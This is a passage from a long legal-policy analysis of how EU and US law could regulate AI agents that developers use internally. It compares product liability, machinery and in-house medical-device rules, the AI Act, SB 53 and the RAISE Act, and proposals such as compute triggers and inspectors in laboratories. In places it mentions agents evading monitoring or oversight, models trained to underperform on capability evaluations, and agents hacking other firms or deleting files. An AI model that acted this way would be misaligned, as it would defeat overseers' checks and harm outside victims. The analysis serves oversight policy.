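The Californian case shows how much depends on the place of first use. The teacher loses the same photographs to the same agent, but she probably has no claim under the Directive. She could argue that an agent running commands on a server in Ireland is in use in the Union. This argument has some chance because courts interpret exemptions strictly, but it stretches "use" to cover any place the software reaches.

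Otherwise she would have to rely on national law, under which she might need to prove that the developer was at fault. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made such claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it. In October 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) described a growing debate over who should be responsible when AI agents cause harm during testing or before commercial deployment. EU lawmakers disagree about whether to bring back AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

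The position changes if staff in both places use the agent and an engineer in California gives the fatal instruction. The defence depends on whether the manufacturer put the product into service, not on which session caused the damage. If the two offices share one agent on one set of servers, its use in Dublin arguably removes the defence for harm that starts in California. The developer would reply that each office has a separate configuration and so a separate product.

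Variant D raises a question of timing. Suppose that American staff are the only users, the agent deletes the photographs in the third month, and the developer releases it in the EU in the sixth. On a literal reading, the defence fails because the developer has placed the product on the market by the time of the trial. A court would more likely ask whether the developer had done so when the damage occurred, because otherwise the later release would make it liable for an earlier accident.

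In variant C, the agent writes code in California for a program that the developer sells in the EU. The place of first use does not matter, because the program is a product on the market. If a defect in it wipes a customer's photographs, the developer is liable as the program's manufacturer, whether an employee or the agent wrote the faulty line.

### When the victim is a company

Companies cannot claim under the Directive, so it does not cover much of the damage that an internal agent is likely to do. Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of the July 2026 break-in, even if OpenAI's staff had run the test in Dublin. It would have to rely on a contract or another basis in national law. The Directive also does not compensate purely financial loss, so a person who loses a day's pay because an attack shut down their employer's systems cannot claim under it either.

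### Compensation without supervision

The Directive creates liability only after someone has suffered damage. It does not require a developer to test an internal agent, limit its access or report that it exists. A company that expects to pay for accidents has some reason to take these steps anyway, and neither contract terms nor a national cap on damages can reduce its liability. But the incentive is weak if most victims are companies, or if each individual's loss is only a few hundred euros.

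It also depends on victims discovering what happened. The teacher might assume she deleted the photographs herself or that her storage provider lost them. She has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the liable company. Even if she learns of them late, her right normally ends ten years after the agent first went into service.

Only the parties to a lawsuit have the right to disclosure, so these claims give regulators no view of internal systems. Disclosure is limited to necessary and proportionate evidence. Courts can keep trade secrets confidential, and according to the preamble, non-specific searches should be avoided. A claimant can therefore obtain the logs of the session in which the agent deleted her files, but not records of everything the agent has done. Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal and supreme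 courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database. If the developer settles with the teacher before such a judgment, it need not tell any authority that the agent exists.

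## Machinery and hospital-made medical devices: own use in older product law

The Product Liability Directive applies only once an internal product has caused damage. Two older branches of EU law regulate products that makers keep for their own use, and they apply before anyone is hurt. Machinery law gives a factory that builds a machine for itself the same main duties as a company that sells machines. Medical devices law lets hospitals make devices for their own patients under lighter rules if they document and justify what they do. Neither covers the internal agent, which has no moving parts and no medical purpose, but both show how EU legislators have deliberately regulated own use.

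### Machines that a factory builds for itself

The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006) defines a manufacturer as anyone who designs or makes machinery and is responsible for its conformity with a view to placing it on the market "under his own name or trademark or for his own use". It defines putting into service as "the first use, for its intended purpose, in the Community, of machinery" that the Directive covers.

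The wording is clumsy, since a company that keeps a machine does not place it on the market. The European Commission clarifies in its guide to the Directive that someone who builds a machine for their own use has all of a manufacturer's duties and must fulfil them before putting the machine into service.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027, is clearer. Its definition of a manufacturer covers anyone who makes machinery and either markets it under their own name or "puts those products into service for its own use". Under both laws, putting into service means the first use in the Union for the intended purpose and, unlike under the AI Act, does not require a supply.

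Suppose a bottling plant in Lyon builds a robotic arm to stack crates on its own production line. Before the arm's first working shift, the plant must:

- assess the risks, by defining what the arm is for and how people might misuse it, identifying the hazards, and estimating how severe and how likely an injury is;
- remove or reduce those risks, through safer design where possible, then through guards, and only then through warnings;
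- compile a technical file and write instructions;
- carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking.

A worker will eventually reach into the arm's path to straighten a crate. The plant can foresee this, so a sign forbidding it is not enough. The plant might slow the arm down, or put it behind a fence with a gate that cuts the power when opened.

The plant can assess the arm's conformity itself. An outside body has to take part only for the more dangerous machines listed in Annex IV, such as certain metal presses, and only if the maker has not fully followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. So even under "full duties", a company that makes a machine for its own use often checks and signs off its own work.

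Under the new Regulation, the plant must also keep the technical file for at least ten years. It must hand over the arm's source code or programming logic if an authority needs it to check the arm's safety and gives reasons. If the arm turns out to be non-compliant and dangerous, the plant must correct it and immediately inform the authorities of the country where it put the arm into service.

### Assembly, imports and testing

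The European Commission's guide describes several cases in which a company can't avoid the own-use rule. If the company joins machines from different suppliers into one line, it is the manufacturer of that line. If it moves an old machine from its factory in Ohio to Lyon, it puts the machine into service in the Union for the first time, so the machine must comply like a new one.

The plant may also run the arm to test it before it complies. The tests must be short, limited and under the manufacturer's full control, and the plant must not use them for production "as a way of getting around the legislation". Meanwhile, workplace safety law protects the people involved.

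The research exclusion is also narrow. It covers only machinery specially designed and built for research and for temporary use in a laboratory. According to the Commission, it does not cover equipment that a laboratory installs permanently for general research or equipment that will outlast the project it was built for.

### Why worker safety justified the rule

The summary of the Directive on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives the protection of workers and the public as a main benefit of the rules. (It also states that the Directive applies only when products are first placed on the market, which leaves out own use entirely.)

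Worker safety is a good reason to cover own use, and workers may even need the law more when their employer builds the machine. An employer that buys a machine can demand the supplier's documents and refuse a bad design, but no independent buyer checks a machine the employer builds itself before workers have to use it. Without the own-use rule, an employer could also save money by building machines that would be illegal to sell.

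Workplace law alone would not fill this gap well. It governs how an employer uses equipment, while machinery law governs how the maker designs it. A safety fence is easier to include in the original design than to add later. The two sets of rules work together after an accident. Inspectors can check a machine built in-house on the factory floor, and the workplace authorities can forbid its use if the risk is serious.

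### Medical devices made and used in hospitals

Hospitals sometimes make devices because no company sells what their patients need. Under Article 5(4) of Regulation 2017/745, the EU's main law on medical devices, a device that a health institution makes and uses itself counts as put into service. This is a deeming rule like the one for AI models in recital 97 of the AI Act, but it is in a binding article.

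On its own, Article 5(4) would subject a hospital to much the same duties as a commercial manufacturer, but Article 5(5) lifts most of them. The device must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements in Annex I, but it does not need a CE marking if the hospital meets certain conditions. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023), a non-binding text from a body that represents all the member states, explains most of these conditions.

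| Condition | What the hospital has to do |
|---|---|
| No transfer | Keep the device within its own legal entity, which may include several hospitals under one organiser |
| Quality management | Run a documented system that covers risks, manufacture, traceability and monitoring |
| No equivalent on the market | Show that no CE-marked device meets the specific needs of the patient group, or meets them well enough |
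| Information for the authority | Explain on request why it makes, modifies and uses the device |
| Public declaration | Publish its name, the device's identity and any safety requirements that the device does not fully meet, with reasons |
| Documentation | Describe the facility, the manufacturing process, the design, the performance and the intended purpose in enough detail for an authority to check safety |
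| Manufacture as documented | Make every device in line with that documentation |
| Review of use | Learn from clinical experience and correct faults |
| No industrial scale | Make no more devices than its patients are likely to need |

The condition on equivalent devices is the most unusual, because it allows own use only when no suitable device is on the market. A children's hospital may build its own hormone test if the tests on sale are only for adults and children's values differ significantly from adults'. If a company later sells a suitable test for children, the hospital's original justification remains valid, but it should start moving to the commercial product.

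"Industrial scale" has no definition. The Coordination Group considers volume, commercial aspects and the manufacturing process case by case. It adds that analysing a large number of samples does not by itself put a test on an industrial scale. It also excludes devices that a hospital makes purely for financial reasons.

Member states can inspect hospitals and restrict particular types of in-house device. The Regulation does not require hospitals to notify anyone when they start using such a device, although national law may.

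Software can qualify, and the guidance gives the example of a program that a hospital writes for its own staff to use on site. The guidance also allows remote use, as long as no other legal entity receives the program. An app that patients use at home does not qualify.

### The burden on hospitals and the current revision

The conditions have applied to medical devices in general since May 2021. Most evidence of how hospitals have coped with them comes from laboratory organisations, which work under a parallel regulation on in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood). The EU postponed some of the conditions for these tests.

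The European federation for laboratory medicine, EFLM, welcomes plans to drop the justification about equivalent devices and to recognise the quality systems that laboratories already have. This suggests that its members find both requirements burdensome, but they have an interest in lighter rules. The federation's support is also weak evidence about hospitals that write software or build instruments.

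The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise both regulations. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, the proposal would let hospitals transfer in-house devices to other institutions if this served public health, and would reduce the information hospitals must give the authorities.

Sources disagree about how broadly the proposal would remove the condition on equivalent devices. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* reports a general removal, while the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* mentions removal only for in vitro diagnostics. A side-by-side comparison of the texts by LabMed, a British association for laboratory medicine, confirms the removal for diagnostics but does not cover other devices.

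LabMed's comparison also shows that accredited laboratories would no longer need detailed documentation, even for diagnostic tests in the highest risk class. Institutions could transfer devices to each other, but both would have to keep them traceable, and the recipient would have to report incidents to the maker.

None of this is law yet. In June 2026, governments supported the proposal's aims but were still examining the text, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*. The European Parliament planned to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). BioMed Alliance, a group of biomedical organisations, particularly welcomes the changes for in-house diagnostics but warns that other parts of the proposal could lower safety standards and reduce transparency.

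### The machinery rules applied to the internal agent

If the EU treated the agent in variant B like the arm in Lyon, the developer would have to finish a risk assessment, a technical file and a signed declaration before staff in Dublin could use the agent for real work. These duties would be much heavier than those the AI Act now places on a coding agent as a system.

The rule on testing would carry over to AI especially well, because barring production during tests would settle most disputes about when an internal rollout stops being an experiment.

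The content of the assessment would be harder to transfer. Engineers know how a robot arm injures people and how to test a safety fence, and they have detailed standards for both. AI developers have no comparable agreement on how to show that a highly capable agent will not evade monitoring or attack another company, so a developer could sign the declaration in good faith with little evidence that its agent is safe.

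The argument from worker safety does not apply directly either, because an AI agent mostly endangers people outside the company. But the principle behind it still applies, because an agent, like the home-made arm, is no safer just because its developer has not sold it. Outsiders may have an even stronger claim to protection than workers, since they do not know the agent exists and cannot complain to its owner.

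This secrecy exposes a weakness in the machinery rules, which do not require the plant in Lyon to tell an authority that it has built an arm. The lack of notification is tolerable for a machine that inspectors can see and whose accidents send people to hospital, but an authority could easily never learn of an internal AI agent.

### The hospital conditions applied to the internal agent

The hospital rules deal with secrecy better, because the public declaration would at least reveal that an internal system exists and what it is for. A hospital's declaration does not contain the design, so although developers would object that publishing a similar one helps competitors, they could probably do it without revealing how they trained the model. The duties to keep documentation, review experience and answer the authority's questions would also suit an AI company, which already has logs of what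 its agents do.

Oddly, under the ban on transfers, a Dublin branch could use the agent remotely but an Irish subsidiary could not, even if the subsidiary's engineers did the same work under the same supervision.

The condition on equivalent products would push staff towards released models for ordinary tasks, and outsiders have at least had a chance to find faults in those models. But a frontier developer could meet the condition for its internal model just by showing that no model on sale is as capable. The most capable models, which may also be the most dangerous, would therefore qualify most easily for lighter rules.

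The limit on industrial scale has the same weakness for AI as the one-tonne limit in chemicals law, because software is easy to copy. An authority would have to consider how many copies of the agent are running and what they can access.

More fundamentally, the comparison is doubtful because hospitals get lighter duties for treating patients and making devices that patients would otherwise lack, while an AI company builds a coding agent to make money. The Coordination Group excludes even a hospital's devices if the motive is purely financial. Lighter duties also require a full set of safety requirements for the law to relax. The AI Act has no such set for coding agents, so a developer that accepted the hospital conditions would mostly take on new duties.

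### A model that changes every week

The Lyon arm has a serial number and a year of construction, and its technical file should still describe it five years later. But if the developer replaces the model inside its agent every Monday, a technical file that was accurate last month may describe a system that nobody uses any more.

Machinery law also uses the concept of substantial modification, but defines it more narrowly than the Cyber Resilience Act does. Under the new Regulation, a change counts only if the manufacturer did not plan it, if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and if the machine then needs new guards that affect its safety controls, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. An update that makes an agent much better at hacking would not meet this definition, because the developer would have planned it and it would not require such guards or measures.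 But if every weekly update required a new assessment, the developer would stop updating or no longer take the assessments seriously.

The hospital rules are more flexible, since the Coordination Group asks hospitals to evaluate and document critical changes and to keep the file up to date. Under the proposed revision, a commercial manufacturer could agree on a plan for future changes with its certification body and then make those changes without fresh approval. Solicitors Journal connects this proposal with AI-enabled devices.

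Such a plan works if the manufacturer can predict what a change will do. A developer can specify in advance how it will train the next version, but it often has to test that version to find out what it can do. The assumption of a stable product therefore fails for a frontier model, and a plan for changes would solve this problem only if it required new tests before each important upgrade.

### An agent without a fixed purpose

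Under both machinery laws, a machine consists of parts joined "for a specific application". Recital 12 of the Directive extends putting into service to any reasonably foreseeable purpose, so a factory cannot avoid the rules by describing a machine's purpose narrowly. In-house medical devices need a documented purpose and a defined group of patients. If a hospital gives a CE-marked device a new purpose, it must meet the Article 5(5) conditions for that use.

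The internal agent has no comparable limits. It fixes bugs one day and designs experiments or searches a colleague's email the next. If a developer described its purpose as "general assistance to staff", almost any use would fall within that purpose, and the risk assessment would have no clear stopping point. A narrower description would be out of date as soon as an engineer thought of a new use for the agent.

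This assumption fails less completely than the one about stability, because even a developer who cannot list all of an agent's tasks can limit what it is able to do. The developer can withhold passwords, block internet access and require approval before code reaches customers. An assessment based on permissions would resemble the one in Lyon, where the fence matters more than a complete list of reasons someone might reach for a crate.

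### A model that runs abroad

A factory machine is normally in the same building as its operator and the people it might injure. Machinery law can therefore apply to first use in the Union without leaving many people there unprotected. An AI agent, however, can cause harm in the Union while running elsewhere, for example by taking instructions from Dublin and deleting files in Cork while running on servers in California.

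In variant B, the machinery rules would still work, since staff in Dublin use the agent in the Union. Inspection would be harder, because an authority visiting the office could find only laptops and would depend on the developer for records and access. Machinery law lets authorities request source code, but the code would reveal little about a model whose behaviour comes from training.

In variant A, the agent would be outside the machinery rules, like the press in Ohio. So would the agent in variant C, because EU machinery law regulates the goods made for European customers but not the foreign machines that make them. In variant D, the rules would not cover the half-year of American use before the release, because a machine brought over from Ohio must comply only from its first use in the Union.

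The hospital exemption is open only to health institutions established in the Union. An American developer whose servers and staff are all in California could not use a similar exemption, so it would face either the full duties or none.

Medical devices law has one rule for products that stay abroad. As the Medical Device Coordination Group points out, Article 6(2) requires anyone who offers diagnostic or treatment services at a distance to patients in the Union to use devices that comply with EU law. An American laboratory that sells blood tests online to people in Spain must therefore use compliant equipment even if that equipment never leaves the United States, and it cannot claim the in-house exemption.

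A similar rule for AI would cover a developer that used an unreleased system in California to answer legal questions from customers in Madrid. It would not cover an agent that works only for its maker, even if the agent could break into a server in Frankfurt, because it provides no service to anyone in the Union.

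## Proposals for regulating internal deployment

Neither the machinery rules nor the hospital exemption would suit a frontier agent unchanged, so legislators who want to regulate internal deployment would have to extend the AI Act or design something new. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* is a useful place to start, because Kwon and Casper compare the EU's rules as of January 2026 with three American texts: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a federal bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They find the same three gaps in all of them:

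- The scope is unclear, so a company can argue that an internal system is exempt research or that it has not "deployed" the system.
- The law checks a system at particular moments, while the company keeps changing it.
- Regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do, or how staff use them.

On scope, Kwon and Casper largely follow Pistillo and accept that recital 97 brings most internal models within the AI Act. If legislators confirmed this in binding text, the first gap would mostly close for use in the Union, but the other two would remain.

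### What clear coverage of own use would leave open

Even if the Act clearly covered own use, an assessment made on the day staff in Dublin first opened the agent could soon be out of date. An internal agent has no customers who expect it to stay fairly stable, as a released model does, so the developer can train it further on the company's code, connect it to other systems, or split it into variants that develop separately. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then changes daily throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more, although the company considered each change too small to report.

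The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice partly addresses this by linking new assessments to events, such as giving a model more tools or more computing power when it runs (inference compute). But a signatory needs to act only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the changes have materially undermined its earlier safety justification, and it makes that judgment itself. Comparing each version with the last one the company fully assessed, rather than with the one just before it, would help because small changes would then add up. An own-use trigger determines only when the duties begin.

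An authority needs to know a model's training compute, abilities and uses to decide whether the law covers it, but it can demand that information only from a company that the law already covers. Internal models also lack the public scrutiny that could otherwise alert the authority.

Clear coverage would help somewhat more here than Kwon and Casper suggest. They point out that the Code requires a detailed report on a model only when the provider places it on the market, so for internal models the AI Office mainly receives a high-level description of the company's safety framework. If own use counted as placing on the market, the company would also have to submit the detailed report and the notification that Article 52 already requires before a release. The Office would still rely on the company to send these documents and to describe the model accurately.

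Access to a model can be slow even when its existence is public. The EU waited three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

### American laws that name internal use

California's and New York's frontier AI laws both address internal use. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with an agreed starting date of 1 January 2027.

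The duties on internal use apply to "large frontier developers". In California, these are companies with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. New York adopted the same thresholds. The internal agent's model was trained with exactly 10^26 operations, and California also counts later training, so the first round of fine-tuning would take the model over the state's threshold.

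| Duty | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use | Yes, with a yearly review | Yes, with a yearly review |
| Review of risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally" | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months |
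| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Registration of developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years |
| Anonymous channel for staff who report concerns | Yes | No |

The public framework must cover the risk that a model circumvents the company's oversight, which is one of the main reasons to worry about internal agents. But neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to how long staff use the model, how many use it, or how much the company relies on the results. Both laws also define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so the fuller public reports are due only when the model is released.

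Kwon and Casper criticise California's quarterly reports because the state receives only summaries, without the underlying evaluation data, and cannot independently check them. Officials would learn from New York's register which companies develop frontier models, but not what those companies run internally. Kwon and Casper suggest that lawmakers could build on the Californian reports by requiring the underlying data and test methods and setting out what happens when a company reports a dangerous capability. In the EU, this would need a new article in the AI Act.

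The federal bill shows how a narrow definition of deployment can weaken rules on internal use. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. The ban would therefore have little effect on a company that never planned to release the model.

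Despite their weaknesses, the state laws cover a case that EU law misses. If the developer in variant A is a large company in California, SB 53 covers its agent even though nobody in the EU uses it. European regulators would not automatically see the results. California may share the reports with its own legislature, governor and agencies and with the federal government, but Kwon and Casper list no foreign authority among the recipients. The AI Office could ask the developer for a copy of the summary only if the developer sells a model in the EU and the summary helps to show whether that model complies.

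### Broader guidance from the Commission

The Commission could act fastest by rewriting its guidelines on general-purpose models. It could state that a model is on the market once staff in the Union use it for regular work, wherever the servers are, and that testing ends once the company relies on the output. Pistillo and Apollo Research argue for a broad reading, and Andrš considers such a reading possible. Kwon and Casper mention guidance as one way to clarify the scope.

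Commission guidance would need no vote in Parliament, and companies would at least know how the AI Office intended to treat them. But guidance cannot amend the Act, so a developer that challenged a fine could still argue that the case against it rested on a recital. Guidance also cannot remove the words "in the Union" from the Act, so variant A would stay outside its scope.

### An own-use trigger for models

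Legislators could settle the matter by amending the AI Act. The drafting described here is an illustration, not a published proposal.

The smallest amendment would move recital 97's integration rule, its internal-process exception and its sentence on systemic risk into an article. A developer would then become the provider of a model when it put a system containing that model into service in the Union for its own use. This would remove the best legal argument of companies that do not accept the Commission's reading and change little for those that already do.

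A more thorough amendment would add general-purpose models to the definition of putting into service in Article 3(11), and change the Act's scope and its definition of provider to match. Instead of the condition about intended purpose, which a general-purpose model hardly has, it should use the Product Liability Directive's test of first use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. The research exclusion in Article 3(63) would also have to end at that first use, because developers could otherwise keep claiming it by calling a model already in use a prototype.

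Either amendment would make the duties in variant B much more certain but would not affect variant A. Either would also give the developer a stronger incentive to keep the agent out of Dublin.

The EU can amend the Act quickly. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, but it mostly postponed or relaxed duties. New duties for frontier developers would probably meet more resistance.

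The Commission's consultation on the planned revision of the New Legislative Framework did not cover own use, although the revision seems a natural occasion for a general rule on it. Even if legislators added own use to the framework's template, they would have to amend the AI Act separately.

### Lighter duties for models kept in-house

An own-use trigger could come with lighter duties, as medical devices law provides for hospitals. This is also an illustration, not a published proposal.

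A new article could exempt a developer from publishing a training summary and writing documentation for outside customers if it keeps the model within its corporate group. In return, the developer would have to tell the AI Office that the model exists, how much compute went into it and what staff use it for, and update this notice when the use changes significantly. It would also have to keep records of how the model behaves.

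The exemption should not cover the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. If it did, companies would have a reason to keep their most dangerous models unreleased for as long as possible. Retaining these duties makes the lighter regime less attractive to developers, since assessing and reducing systemic risks is most of the compliance work. The regime's main benefits would be removing paperwork that makes no sense for an unreleased model and requiring developers to notify the authorities about such models.

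### Triggers based on compute, capability or function

A law could also impose duties when a model reaches a certain size, shows a certain ability or is used for a certain kind of work, regardless of whether it has been supplied to others or put into service for own use. Kwon and Casper describe several such triggers without recommending any.

Training compute is the easiest trigger to build into the AI Act, which already uses a compute threshold to presume systemic risk. Legislators would only have to make the duties in Article 55 start when a model crosses that threshold instead of when the provider places it on the market. Developers know in advance when a model will cross it, so the duties could begin before any employee uses the model. But a distilled model can be very capable and still fall below the threshold.

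A limit on cumulative inference compute would instead be based on how much a company has used a model. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it processes, so one with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. Under a hypothetical limit of 10^24 operations, it could process about five trillion tokens. A company whose agents process ten billion tokens a day would reach the limit after about 500 days.

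Such a limit is hard to dispute and restricts how much a company can use a model before complying, but it does not follow risk closely. An agent could break into another company's servers while processing ten million tokens, 0.0002% of the allowance, and an assistant that only summarises meetings could eventually use all of it.

Triggers based on a model's capabilities follow risk better. The duties might begin when evaluations show that a model can deceive people skilfully, act autonomously beyond set limits, or give advanced help with biology or chemistry. But a company could train a model to do badly on those evaluations, and the authorities would have to keep revising the list of capabilities.

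Under a functional trigger, the duties would start when a company relies on a system for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs it with fewer safeguards. This trigger suits the internal agent best because it would apply even if the company calls the work research. Its weakness is that regulators would have to learn about the use from the company.

It seems sensible to combine these tests. Training compute could determine who must notify the AI Office, because it is known early and fairly easy to check. Function and capability could then determine which internal systems need the full assessment. The second test should be better targeted, because an unnecessary assessment could delay useful work for months, while an unnecessary notification would only mean filling in a form.

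### EU inspectors inside laboratories

Hungary has made the most far-reaching proposal. In October 2026 its government published an informal discussion paper that, according to Bede (2026), calls for a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. These experts could join a company while it is still developing and testing a model, assess the risks, and slow down or stop the development of models they considered too risky. Hungary's science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted the idea at a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels on 1 December.

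Tanács noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently made similar suggestions, including a role for independent outside experts, but argued that voluntary promises are not enough. Anthropic's conduct gives this argument some support. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026), Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from Britain's AI Security Institute before release, and a few days later committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but it can still withdraw access that it offers voluntarily.

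Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has taken a softer line. In September she said she would invite the main frontier companies to discuss how the EU could support the industry's own efforts to "pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026).

Inspectors would address both gaps that an own-use trigger leaves, because they would learn about models without waiting for a report and could follow changes between assessments. The American nuclear industry provides a precedent, as the regulator's inspectors work on site and have real-time access to monitoring data.

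The legal changes would be considerable. The AI Office can already request information, evaluate particular models and demand corrections, but legislators would have to create a standing right to be present in a laboratory and a power to halt development. Most of the relevant laboratories are in the United States, where EU officials cannot enter a building without consent. The EU could make access a condition of selling models in Europe, but a company that sold nothing there could refuse.

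The EU would also have to find the inspectors. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Placing four experts in each of five companies would take 20 people, more than half of that unit. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers call for Europe to expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it.

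Martino Lena argues that access is necessary but not sufficient, because companies still decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. For example, when OpenAI measured the dangerous capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. OpenAI cautiously chose to risk overestimating the model's capabilities rather than underestimating them, but an inspector might mistake that choice for a technical necessity. Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's lifecycle where such judgments occur, which would help inspectors know what to ask. She also proposes that the next version of the Code require companies to disclose and explain their choices at each point.

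The table compares the proposals and shows whether each would cover variant A, in which the agent and all its users stay in the United States.

| Proposal | Text that would change | Origin | Covers variant A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader guidance | Commission guidelines on general-purpose models | Follows the reading of Pistillo and Apollo Research | No |
| Own-use trigger for models | AI Act, Articles 2 and 3 | Illustration | No |
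| Lighter duties for in-house models | New article in the AI Act | Illustration, based on medical devices law | No |
| Regular confidential reports | New article in the AI Act | Kwon and Casper, building on SB 53 | Only if the developer also sells in the EU |
| Compute, capability or functional trigger | AI Act, Articles 2, 3 and 55 | Kwon and Casper, as options | Only if the developer also sells in the EU |
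| Inspectors in laboratories | New powers in the AI Act | Hungary | Only with consent, or as a condition of selling in the EU |

### Whether the EU has the power to legislate

Most EU product law relies on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the internal market. Opponents of regulating internal deployment could argue that a model that never leaves its developer does not enter that market. Article 114 is not a general power to regulate businesses. In 2000, the Court of Justice annulled a directive against tobacco advertising because it banned advertising even on posters and ashtrays, and that ban did nothing to help trade between member states.

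This objection is weak against an own-use trigger. Machinery law relies on the same treaty power and has long covered machines built for own use. The AI Act also relies mainly on Article 114 and already covers own use of systems. Legislators could add that separate national rules on internal AI would distort competition, because a laboratory in a strict country would have costs that a rival across the border avoided. They would need some evidence that member states were likely to adopt such rules.

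The Hungarian proposal is more open to legal challenge. A power to stop the development of a model that nobody plans to sell has little to do with trade, and it comes close to national security, which the treaties leave to member states. The EU could instead use Article 352, which allows action where the treaties give no specific power, but every government would have to agree.

### Conduct outside the Union

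None of the proposals gives the EU direct authority over a laboratory in California. The Court of Justice has accepted that competition law can apply to foreign conduct if its effects in the EU are foreseeable, immediate and substantial. An AI agent writing code inside a US company does not have such effects until something goes wrong, so this test would not justify imposing duties before then.

Conditions on market access are a more promising approach. EU law bans the sale of cosmetics if the manufacturer relied on new animal tests to prove their safety, and in 2016 the Court of Justice applied this ban to tests carried out outside the EU. Legislators could similarly bar a commercial model from the market if its developer had not managed the risks of the internal models that helped to build it. Kwon and Casper mention a related sanction that would stop a company from releasing models until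 it shows that its internal use complies with the rules.

Such a rule would work well in variant D, where the developer wants to release the model in the EU, and in variant C, where it sells a product that the agent helped to write. It would fail against a company with nothing to sell in Europe. The American government might also treat it as a trade barrier. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Commissioner Virkkunen has acknowledged American opposition to international AI rules. The EU nonetheless supports an initiative led by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, and Tanács wants the EU to propose an international agreement. For variant A, an agreement that included the United States would do more than any amendment to EU product law.

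### Research, secrecy and cost

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research, and developers could object that rules on internal models regulate experiments. Kwon and Casper accept that a badly drawn line could burden legitimate research. The strength of the objection depends on the duty. A duty to notify the AI Office of a model does not prevent any experiment. An inspector's order to stop a training run, however, interferes directly with research and would need a strong justification and a quick way to challenge it in court. Legislators could also keep the existing exclusion for models that serve only science, which would protect most academic work.

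Trade secrets are a more practical worry. An internal model may be a company's most valuable asset, and an authority that holds details of several such models becomes a target for spies. The AI Act already requires authorities to protect confidential information, and Kwon and Casper point to banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals as industries that manage similar risks. Inspectors could read sensitive material on the company's premises without taking copies.

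The value of these models is also a reason to regulate them. Kwon and Casper argue that competition discourages companies from protecting internal models properly, because isolated computers, strict access controls and monitoring for insider threats slow down work. A company that considers its model too valuable to show to a regulator should readily accept a duty to protect it from theft.

On the compliance burden, they reply that developers already do the necessary safety work for released models, and that extending it to comparable internal models adds little. This is convincing for a model that the company will release anyway, since the company mainly has to do the work earlier, but less so for a company that runs many experimental variants with unusual permissions and no release date. Continuous logging and repeated assessments would take that company significant time, which is another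 reason to reserve the full duties for systems that a company relies on for important work.

### Whether existing law is enough

Some may think these proposals are unnecessary because criminal, labour and data protection law also apply inside companies. The Commission seems content with existing law, at least in public. Uuk reports that Virkkunen has praised the AI Act as a strong basis for dealing with the problems AI agents cause.

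Criminal law deals poorly with accidents. EU law requires member states to punish hacking only when it is intentional. If nobody at a company told an AI agent to break into another firm's servers, prosecutors would struggle to find anyone who intended it. The company might be liable for negligence under national law, but only after the harm had occurred.

Labour law requires employers to assess dangers at work before anyone gets hurt and, in many countries, to consult staff about new technology. These rules protect employees, so they would help an engineer whose employer used the agent to monitor her, but not a stranger whose files the agent deleted.

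Data protection law is the best of the three, because it applies to internal use and requires a company to assess high-risk processing before it starts. Regulators can impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. If the internal agent searches staff emails in Dublin, the developer may well have to carry out such an assessment. But the assessment concerns risks from processing personal data. An agent that designs experiments and trains its successor may use very little personal data, and the developer could then comply fully without considering whether the agent might evade its controls.
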